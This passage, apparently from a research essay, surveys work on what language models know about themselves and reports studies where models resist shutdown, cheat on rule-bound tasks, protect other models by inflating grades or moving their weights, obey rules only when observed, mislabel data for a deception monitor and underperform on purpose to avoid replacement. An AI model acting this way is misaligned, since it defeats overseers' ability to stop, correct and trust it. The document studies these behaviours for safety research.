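where z is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for an answer without it, and w is how strongly training favours the answer. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader. These succeed 60% of the time, and the others 40%. If a round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their success, the share that involve the grader rises to 0.06 / 0.42, or about 14%. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely matched how traits changed in real language models.

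In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a similar way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The online essay *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis from a simple mathematical model.

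As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in each of 20 rounds of training, any approach that beats honest effort becomes 1.5 times as common relative to it. At the start, a trick that works in only one environment is a tenth as common as honest effort, and thinking about the grader, which helps in every environment, is a thousandth as common. If all 20 rounds use the same environment, both grow about 3,300-fold, and the trick ends up in 99% of answers. If every round uses a different environment with its own trick, each trick grows only 1.5-fold, while thinking about the grader still grows 3,300-fold and ends up in about 74% of answers.

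This is a more precise version of Turner's concession that training on many unrelated games could strengthen thoughts about reward. It assumes that thinking about the grader in one environment carries over fully to the next. The o3 results fit the prediction, but Højmark and colleagues did not test it, because they did not compare runs with more and less varied training.

### Cheating without tampering

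The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%.

This is a rate of cheating, which is a broader category than tampering. The kinds of cheating that AISI lists from earlier work include looking for the scoring function, searching online for existing solutions and writing fixed answers into a program. A model that copies a solution breaks the rules of the task but leaves the scoring process intact. One that finds and reads the scoring function has learned about its reward channel without altering it. Only a model that changes the function, the tests or the recorded result has tampered. AISI's use of "cheating" does not imply that a model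 meant to deceive anyone. A cheating rate alone cannot show whether a model foresaw the benefit of a shortcut or repeated one that its training had reinforced, and it is not evidence of a self-model.

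## What language models know about themselves and the machines they run on

When asked what it runs on, a language model will usually answer that it is a neural network on graphics processors in a data centre. The robots' self-models include nothing like this, but the answer may have little to do with the particular machine that produced it.

### Three sources of self-knowledge

When a language model states a fact about itself or its hardware, it could have learned that fact from its training text, which contains many descriptions of AI systems. The fact might also be in the prompt, or the model might look it up with a tool. The model might also have some access to its own activations, the numbers its network computes while it works on an answer.

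When a language model correctly says that it runs on a graphics processor, it is right only because most models do and the training text reflects this. If an engineer copies the model to an ordinary processor and asks again, the network does the same calculation more slowly and gives the same answer, which is now wrong. If the engineer mentions the new processor in the prompt, the model can get the answer from there. Access to its own state would be a plausible explanation only if the answer changed with the hardware while the prompt stayed the same. Such a change is possible in principle, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

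In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to. That description is accurate but not grounded, since it would stay the same even if the model were not a transformer. Lindsey counts a self-description as introspective only if it is accurate and grounded, the model did not infer it from its own earlier output, and the model registered the state before describing it. For example, if someone stimulates a network so that it tends to produce the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin its answer as usual and end with "love" without having recognised anything.

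### Questions about the model's situation

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. According to Inspect Evals' *SAD*, it has 16 tasks and over 12,000 questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* lists seven categories:

| Category | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Facts | Answer questions about language models and about itself |
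| Influence | Judge what it can affect in the world |
| Stages | Tell whether a text comes from training, testing or real use |
| Self-recognition | Pick out text that it wrote |
| Introspection | Predict its own answer, or count the chunks of text (tokens) it receives |
| Identity leverage | Follow instructions that depend on what it is, such as replying in Italian if it can't bake a pizza |
| Anti-imitation | Respond in a way that copying its training text would not produce |

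In December 2025, Inspect Evals ran five of the tasks on two models from 2024. The stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, received a prompt reminding it that it was a language model. It correctly answered 85.7% of the questions about language models and 83.5% of those about its influence. It was right 46.8% of the time when asked at which of four stages it would have encountered a text. It scored 51.6% on distinguishing evaluation from real use, which is about chance. A model that had learned about itself mainly from text would show this pattern, because text describes language models in general but not what is happening to a particular model now.

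These results are mainly of historical interest. The newest models in Stanford AIMS Lab's ranking date from September 2024. The ranking covers only 11% of possible model-question pairs, which may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo comes second. The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores.

### Describing a trained behaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) tested models for knowledge about themselves that they could not have got from general descriptions of AI. They fine-tuned (further trained) finished models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code. The examples never named the behaviour, but the models could describe it, and one trained on insecure code stated that its code was insecure. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) points out that nobody had trained the models to report on themselves.

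A change to the stored program therefore changed how the model described itself, but the model may not have inspected anything. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* found that either a very small addition to the weights or one fixed list of numbers added to the activations was enough to produce this self-description. A constant push towards insecure code might influence everything the model writes, including its answers about itself.

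This would also explain why the effect weakens when the behaviour appears only after a trigger, as *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found. Without the trigger, there may be little push to influence the answer. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes the untrained ability as unreliable and instead trains models to report what they have learned. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make decisions well before they could report faithfully on them, so a model can follow a rule for much of its training without being able to describe it. The ability to report then emerged sharply.

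### Detecting an inserted concept

Lindsey changed the activations directly. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations when it read "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average for other words. He added this pattern to the activations at one layer while the model answered a question. In symbols,

$$v_w = h(w) - \bar{h}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v_w$$

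where h(w) is the activation for word w, $\bar{h}$ is the average for other words and α is the strength of the insertion. The prompt explained that a researcher might insert a thought and asked whether the model detected one. A success required a coherent answer that reported an inserted thought and named the right concept, and the model had to report the detection before it mentioned the word.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 words. This figure is favourable because Lindsey chose the layer and strength that worked best. The standard versions of the Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion.

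Several controls make simple explanations less likely. The insertions did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Random patterns had to be much stronger before the model detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. The model might have reported a detection only because doing so let it talk about the concept, so Lindsey also tried a prompt that let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%.

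The model's ability to detect an inserted concept depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, inserting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept. In another trial, where the inserted concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

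In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it did not belong. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal state, much as the fly with the rotated head compared the movement it had commanded with the movement it saw.

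Models rarely report tampering unprompted. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers altered the output of 19 models in the middle of an answer. All 19 assigned lower probabilities to the text after the change, but almost none reported tampering. When a model did mention something odd, it attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

### Does the model detect the change or only that something is odd?

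In Lindsey's main test, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore added trials in which they left the model's activations alone but prompted it to be obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B distinguished trials with concepts inserted into their activations from normal trials at better than chance, but they also labelled many of the obsession trials as insertions. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

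The robot arm's prediction error alone was a similarly general warning. Such a warning would still be useful for detecting damage, but it would not show that a person had interfered with the model.

In a later experiment, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) inserted concepts into models that accept pictures as well as text, and asked them to list what they saw separately from what they were thinking. Gemma-3-27B detected 45% of 100 new concepts, and in 33% of cases it named the concept as a thought rather than as part of the picture. Its false alarm rate was 0.3% over 972 trials. Singh and colleagues had found that the same model could not reliably tell an insertion from a manipulated prompt, so the model may separate its internal state from pictures more easily than from text.

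Small models can appear to detect an inserted concept only because the insertion makes them more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports this effect even on questions whose correct answer was plainly "no".

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested changes that are closer to damage. He switched off, rescaled or added noise to parts of the computation in eight open models with up to about 15 billion parameters. He then measured the probability that a model's report from an altered run would look more like a detection than its report from an unaltered run, where guessing gives 0.5. The two models he examined most closely scored about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs, and none of the eight did better than chance.

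The same two models' activations did contain information about the alterations, though. A probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, could distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower when Ferrara had altered it. After fine-tuning for this task, a version of that model classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones correctly. Without fine-tuning, the models apparently could not reliably use this internal information in their answers.

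Other work supports this explanation. In *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues found that an open model could detect insertions, but only with certain prompts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which light fine-tuning taught models to detect up to 95.5% of insertions and name 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. Low scores from models without this training are poor evidence of what they could learn to report.

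### Lower-precision weights and missing parts

A change to the weights lasts, unlike an inserted concept, which disappears when the experimenter stops adding it. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested one such change, quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. They reduced four open models from 16 bits per weight to 8 or 4, then asked each model whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had.

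The models could not reliably tell whether they had been quantized. Their answers at 8 bits were much like their answers at 16 bits. At 4 bits, some models reported quantization more often and others did not, and the results differed greatly between quantization methods. Showing the models their own writing did not consistently help.

The 8-bit versions may have had little damage to detect, since average test scores barely changed in three of the four models. But Qwen3-32B's reports at 4 bits, averaged over the methods, stayed largely the same, even though one 4-bit version's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 69.1 to 25.8.

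A probe on the activations could distinguish the three precisions almost perfectly after the first quantized layer. The same kind of classifier did little better than chance when given only the models' writing. Izawa and colleagues then trained a small add-on that let a model report its own precision, with 100% accuracy for the quantization method used in training. It failed on other methods, and even on different settings of the same one, because it had learned to recognise particular traces rather than quantization in general. It often misclassified 8-bit models as 16-bit.

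The robot arm's self-model was on a separate, undamaged computer, so the software could compare a reliable prediction with what the cameras recorded. A language model lacks this separate reference, because quantization changes the same network that would have to detect the change. Izawa and colleagues suggest having a model memorise the pattern of its unquantized state and report any departure from it, which would give it a reference similar to the arm's.

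Some weight changes may be easier to notice. A post on vgel.me mentions that an open model could introspect when the experimenter temporarily swapped it for a fine-tuned version. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) set weights to zero in five small models and measured the resulting language problems, but did not test whether the models could report the damage. No one appears to have published a test of whether a model notices removed layers, a faulty memory chip or a move to another processor, though Izawa and colleagues name removed layers as future work.

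### A trained sense of internal state

Geiping (2026) argues in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that models lack such abilities partly because ordinary training never lets them observe their own internal states. People, by contrast, have receptors that signal how far each muscle is stretched, and they can check the resulting sense of position by looking.

Geiping's main example uses a model divided into many small networks called experts. For each token, a router at each layer picks a few of them. The researcher can ask the model which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" in the previous sentence, and check the answer against a record of the computation. With 256 experts, a random guess would be right once in 256 tries. The model could not have learned the answer from general text about AI, because the answer depends on what this network did with this word.

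Geiping found that models could learn to report which expert handled each token, and how uncertain they had been about the next token, without losing other abilities. This is the closest parallel to a robot's joint sensors. It has the same limit as the robots' self-models, since the trainer decides which internal facts the model learns to report. Learning to report its routing would not enable a model to detect a failed cooling fan.

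### Reading the machine through tools

Many AI agents can run commands on a computer. An agent with enough permission can list the running processes, check how much memory is free, read the processor's temperature and search the files. It may find the script that started it, the tests that will grade its work or a program that can stop it.

These readings may describe the wrong machine, because the agent's commands often run on one computer while the model runs on another in a distant data centre. A command that lists graphics processors might then find none, although the model is using several. An agent that took this result as a fact about its own hardware would make the same kind of mistake as a robot that learned its body model from another robot's silhouette.

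Even when the commands run on the right machine, using them is more like reading a thermometer than feeling feverish. The model has to request each reading, which it receives as text and interprets using knowledge from its training. If someone alters the reported temperature, the model's estimate changes with it, whatever the real temperature is. A robot's joint sensors are also instruments that can fail, but their readings arrive at every step, and a learning robot has linked them to the results of thousands of movements.

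A model can learn more about itself with instruments than it would by sensing itself directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter model repaired a copy of itself after the researchers replaced eight rows of one weight matrix with noise. The researchers told it that some values were corrupted but not which ones. It could run code on the copy's weights, read the copy's activations and test it on practice problems.

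The model first tested fixes to the copy's earliest layers, which did not help. It then compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with that matrix's median. In one layer 30 matrix, the largest weight was 1,397 times the median, while no other matrix it checked had a ratio above 163. It capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy on new mathematics problems from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. Capping only the layer 30 matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0%, so the model had found the main fault but made its repair less effective by capping the other matrices. Smaller models from the same family could not repair their copies.

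Fan and colleagues compare this to a broken robot that fixes itself. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the robots that recovered from damage also had intact computers. But an undamaged model made the diagnosis, and it learned about the damaged copy by running measurements, as a technician would, so the experiment does not show that a damaged model would notice its own damage.

The same model also edited its own weights, and in the best of eight sessions this raised accuracy on new problems by 6.6 percentage points. In five sessions it withdrew its edits. It tested each edit in separate runs, leaving its working weights unchanged. This removes one obstacle to self-modification, because the agent does not have to experiment on itself and risk a mistake it cannot undo.

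### Which parts the models represent

A language model without a robot has no limbs to represent, and most of the general vision-language models tested did poorly at identifying a robot's body. What a language model knows about the other parts of its hardware depends on where that knowledge comes from.

| Part | From training text | From tools, given access | From internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
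| Computer and power supply | How such machines usually work | Current readings, if the tools run on the same machine | No published test |
| Weights | How networks store what they learn | Enough detail to find and repair a fault | Some trained behaviours, but not reliably a loss of precision |
| Activations | What they are | Exact values | Occasional detection in some large models, and chance level in many smaller ones |
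| Reward channel | How developers usually score models | The tests or scoring code, if the agent can open them | Signals related to the grader, but little evidence of reliable reports |
| Off switch | That stopping the program ends its activity | The commands or scripts that stop it | Nothing to detect before someone uses it |

The first two columns matter most for tampering. To tamper by foresight, an agent has to predict what a change to its scoring code or off switch would do, which it can do from general knowledge and by looking at the files. Poor introspection therefore offers little protection. It would offer more if the danger were that a model might notice changes its developers had made without telling it, such as a concept inserted during a safety test.

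## Shutdown tests of language models in software and on robots

A language model can predict from what it has read that a shutdown will interrupt its work. To test whether models act on such predictions, researchers have given them a task, warned them of a shutdown partway through and left the shutdown mechanism within their reach. The versions of o3 that sided with their grader had no opportunity to change the grader, but the models in most of these tests could interfere with the shutdown.

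### A warning partway through a task

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had to solve a list of mathematics problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems.

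According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they were given no instruction about it. He doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The researchers then told the models to allow a shutdown. They varied the wording of this instruction and put it either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which developers write and which normally applies to the whole conversation.

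| Instruction to allow shutdown | Model | Trials with resistance (95% interval where available) |
|---|---|---|
| None | o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 | 88–95% |
| In the user's message | GPT-5 | 0% |
| In the user's message | o3 | 2% |
| In the user's message | Grok 4 | 72% |
| The same, even if it interferes with the task | Grok 4 | 67% |
| The same, with priority over every other instruction | Grok 4 | 2% |
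| In the system prompt | o4-mini | 23.4% (20.9–26.1%) |
| Highest rate despite an explicit instruction | Grok 4 | 97% (96–98%) |

The strictest wording cut Grok 4's rate of resisting shutdown to 2%, but Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that the rate rose from 93% to 97% under that wording. The position of the instruction probably explains the difference, because Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt. Developers usually intend the opposite and train models to give the system prompt precedence.

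The intervals are narrow because the researchers ran many trials. These intervals measure chance variation on this one task and don't show how much the rates would change on another.

### The case for unclear instructions

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team offers a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The team thinks the models were trying to finish their task under unclear instructions. The models were told to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more.

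The team rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure, under which the model counted as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning, so even looking at a file first was a failure.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
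| Instruction that compliance takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. A model that never fails in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

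Gemini's written reasoning supports the team's explanation. Whenever the model failed to comply after an advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or save its progress. In 89% of these failures, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

The clearest instruction set priorities and also told the model how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes taken no action, apparently misinterpreting this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may come from correcting that misunderstanding. The team also found that its own instructions worked better than the clarified ones from the original experiment, so small differences in wording matter even when both versions seem clear to a person.

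The warning about replacement appeared only with the clearest instruction. It did not override that instruction, but the test doesn't show whether such a warning matters when the instructions are vague. Thorstad also cites this version as evidence that models comply when they know the reason for a shutdown. The test can't show that, because compliance was already 100% before the team added the reason.

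One commenter under the post argued that the behaviour is worrying even if the team is right about its cause. Staying on helps with almost any task, so a model that works this out for mathematics problems could work it out elsewhere. In the commenter's view, the model's compliance with clear instructions shows only that it gives more weight to obedience than to staying on. One of the researchers replied that the test is evidence only that a model can see that a particular shutdown would block a particular task, not that it has a general tendency to preserve itself.

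The first is enough for tampering by foresight, because a model with the goal of finishing a list of problems already has a reason to interfere with whatever would stop it. The disagreement is about how often that reason will arise and whether instructions will keep outweighing it.

### A replication and a sceptical reading

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication by a participant in a one-week project. With the original code and system prompt, o4-mini resisted shutdown in 15 of 100 runs (interval 8% to 22%), compared with 23.4% in the original study. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100. The replication confirms both the resistance and the remedy, but only for one model on the same task.

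Thorstad gives four reasons why Schlatter and colleagues' results say little about whether people could stop an AI system from causing a catastrophe:

1. Nothing in the task would have caused serious harm.
2. This is one study of one task.
3. Most of the resistance came from Grok 4.
4. Clearer instructions removed it.

The first reason is right, and the fourth is right for the models that Google DeepMind and BlueDot tested. The third is less convincing. Grok 4 stands out when the instruction is in the user's message, but o4-mini still resisted in nearly a quarter of trials when the instruction was in the system prompt, and o3 and GPT-5 resisted in most trials without an instruction. The second reason is also weaker now, because newer tests cover many more tasks.

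### A robot dog with a visible button

In February 2026 Palisade Research, Schlatter's organisation, moved the test to a robot. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model that controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room. The model saw the room through the dog's camera and sent movement commands. A big red button in the room was labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action.

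The model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

Ten trials are enough to show that the behaviour can happen on a real machine, but too few to show how often it does. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the true physical and simulated rates may not differ.

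This is the closest existing test to the household robot with an off switch. Unlike the experiments in which robots learned models of their own arms and legs, it did not require the language model to know how the dog's body worked beyond what its commands would do. The model needed only to read the label and see the button pressed to predict that the patrol would end.

### Models that protect another model

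If a model resists shutdown because it represents its own hardware, it should have less reason to resist when the hardware belongs to something else. In April 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues at two University of California campuses reported an experiment on how models act when their task would lead to another model's shutdown. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that all seven models tested acted to protect the other model.

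In one scenario, the model had to grade another agent's work, which was so poor that an honest grade would get that agent shut down. In another, it had to delete files from a server that held the other agent's weights. The models sometimes inflated the grade, interfered with the shutdown or moved the weights elsewhere. Some followed the rules only when they appeared to be observed. Dawn Song, who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the other agent.

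A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, describes how the original researchers varied the relationship between the two agents. A file or memory recorded how well they had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected the other agent more when the relationship was better. The replication found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios across five models, although its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points.

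The replication then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, protection for the person did not differ significantly from protection for the AI agent. This makes it less likely that the models are especially loyal to other AI systems. They may have been reluctant to harm any colleague, which is close to one explanation Potter and colleagues suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused the task openly and treated the shutdown as unethical.

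The grader's hardware was never at risk, so a model of its own hardware can't explain any of this. The experiment shows that a language model can act to prevent a shutdown without predicting anything about the machine it runs on. It doesn't rule out that such a prediction contributes to the behavior when the language model itself is the target.

*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested that case too. Four models had to evaluate themselves, with or without information about another agent in the context. With that information, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. The other agent's presence gave the models no new information about their own computers, so something else must have caused the increase.

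### Newer models

Two assessments of DeepSeek models from the second half of 2026 found the same pattern as the mathematics problems. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covers tests by Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning alone, but in 2% after an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found interference in 40% of relevant tests without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about these figures because the model often recognised well-known shutdown tests as tests.

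A model might also ignore a shutdown request because it doubts that the request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tried to remove this doubt. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and let the model check the request's digital signature. They counted a model as non-compliant if it refused, postponed the shutdown or carried on with its task.

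The researchers used three collections of programming tasks. The table shows the results for one of them, Terminal-Bench 2. The last column comes from a separate test in which the agent was supposed to ignore an unauthorised stop request that the researchers had hidden in data it read.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it (95% interval) | Stopped for a hidden request (of 32) |
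|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% (42.3–52.7%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% (4.3–9.3%) | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% (24.4–33.8%) | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% (2.0–6.4%) | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% (4.7–10.0%) | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% (1.7–6.0%) | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% (17.3–29.3%) | 1 |

Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of those it could check, which suggests that it ignored the unsigned ones mostly because it could not verify their source. This would also explain why it stopped for only one hidden request. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when asked, and was also the easiest to stop with an unauthorised request.

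Doubt doesn't explain every case, because some models verified the signature and still carried on, writing that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated one warning about its budget as a reason to hurry. But carrying on with a task is a much milder failure than disabling a shutdown mechanism. Biyani and colleagues note that their test can't detect a model that prevents the request from being sent.

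In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied situations with more at stake for the agent. In a typical scenario, the agent learns from its tools that a step its employer needs will lead to the agent's deletion, and a simulated person then leaves the decision to the agent. The benchmark has 142 scenarios, and the researchers ran 15 models through 6,944 episodes in total. They found self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes. The rate for individual models ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

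Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in this test but one of the lower rates in the signature test, so a model doesn't seem to have a single level of shutdown resistance across tests. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Zhang and colleagues also count hesitation, open objections and handing the decision back to the person as self-preservation. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, and in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back, which an employer might well prefer. Still, in 70% of all cases of self-preservation, the step the employer needed never happened.

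### The agent's fate and the agent's task

Most shutdown tests can't show whether an agent resists to avoid being stopped or to finish its task, because the shutdown would interrupt the task. Google DeepMind separated these two reasons by moving the shutdown to the end of the task, and resistance disappeared. This suggests that the unfinished task mattered more than the shutdown itself, at least for the three models tested.

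Zhang and colleagues built pairs of scenarios that require the same decision but differ in who or what it would harm. Agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64% of episodes) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%). In another pair, an agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Both results fit agents that protect a task or the people who depend on it.

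Two other comparisons suggest that the agents' behaviour depended on what would happen to them. One set of agents labelled transcripts to train a device for detecting deception. They mislabelled the deceptive transcripts in 21% of episodes when the device would monitor the agents themselves, and in 7% when it would monitor someone else. Another set took a short knowledge test. They deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not.

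The severity of the threat also mattered. In 12 scenarios, the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that left the agent's data intact. The share of episodes in which agents cited their own fate as a reason fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, but here the stated reasons changed with the situation. The finding also shows, as Google DeepMind's test did not, that a threat to the agent can affect behaviour when the instructions leave room for choice.

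These agents therefore distinguished events that would affect them from events that would affect others. This is a self-model in the broad sense, but its information came from the scenario. The agents read and acted on facts about deletion that the researchers had put in the text.

### Which machine would have stopped

In these experiments, researchers recorded what models did and what reasons they gave, but did not measure whether any model represented its own hardware. They did not examine the models' activations for a representation of the computer, or test whether the models could predict what would happen to it.

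In some of the tests, the machine due to shut down was not the one running the model. BlueDot's participant ran the test inside a sandbox, an isolated software environment, while o4-mini ran on remote servers. The shutdown would have ended the session and the model's access to its tools, but the servers would have kept running for other users. A model that represented this correctly could have treated the warning as a problem for its task but not for its hardware. The robot dog test may be similar. If the dog's language model ran in a data centre, the red button would have switched off the dog but not the computer running the model.

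A model could therefore resist shutdown in these tests even if it had a false representation of its own hardware, or none at all. It only needed to link a message or a button to an outcome it would avoid, usually an unfinished task and sometimes its own deletion.

A more direct test would let an agent work out from files and system readings which computer ran its network. The researchers would then schedule a shutdown of either that computer or another one whose shutdown would interrupt the task equally. If the agent resisted only the shutdown of its own computer, and resisted only the other computer's shutdown after the researchers moved the network there, it would have to be using information about its hardware.
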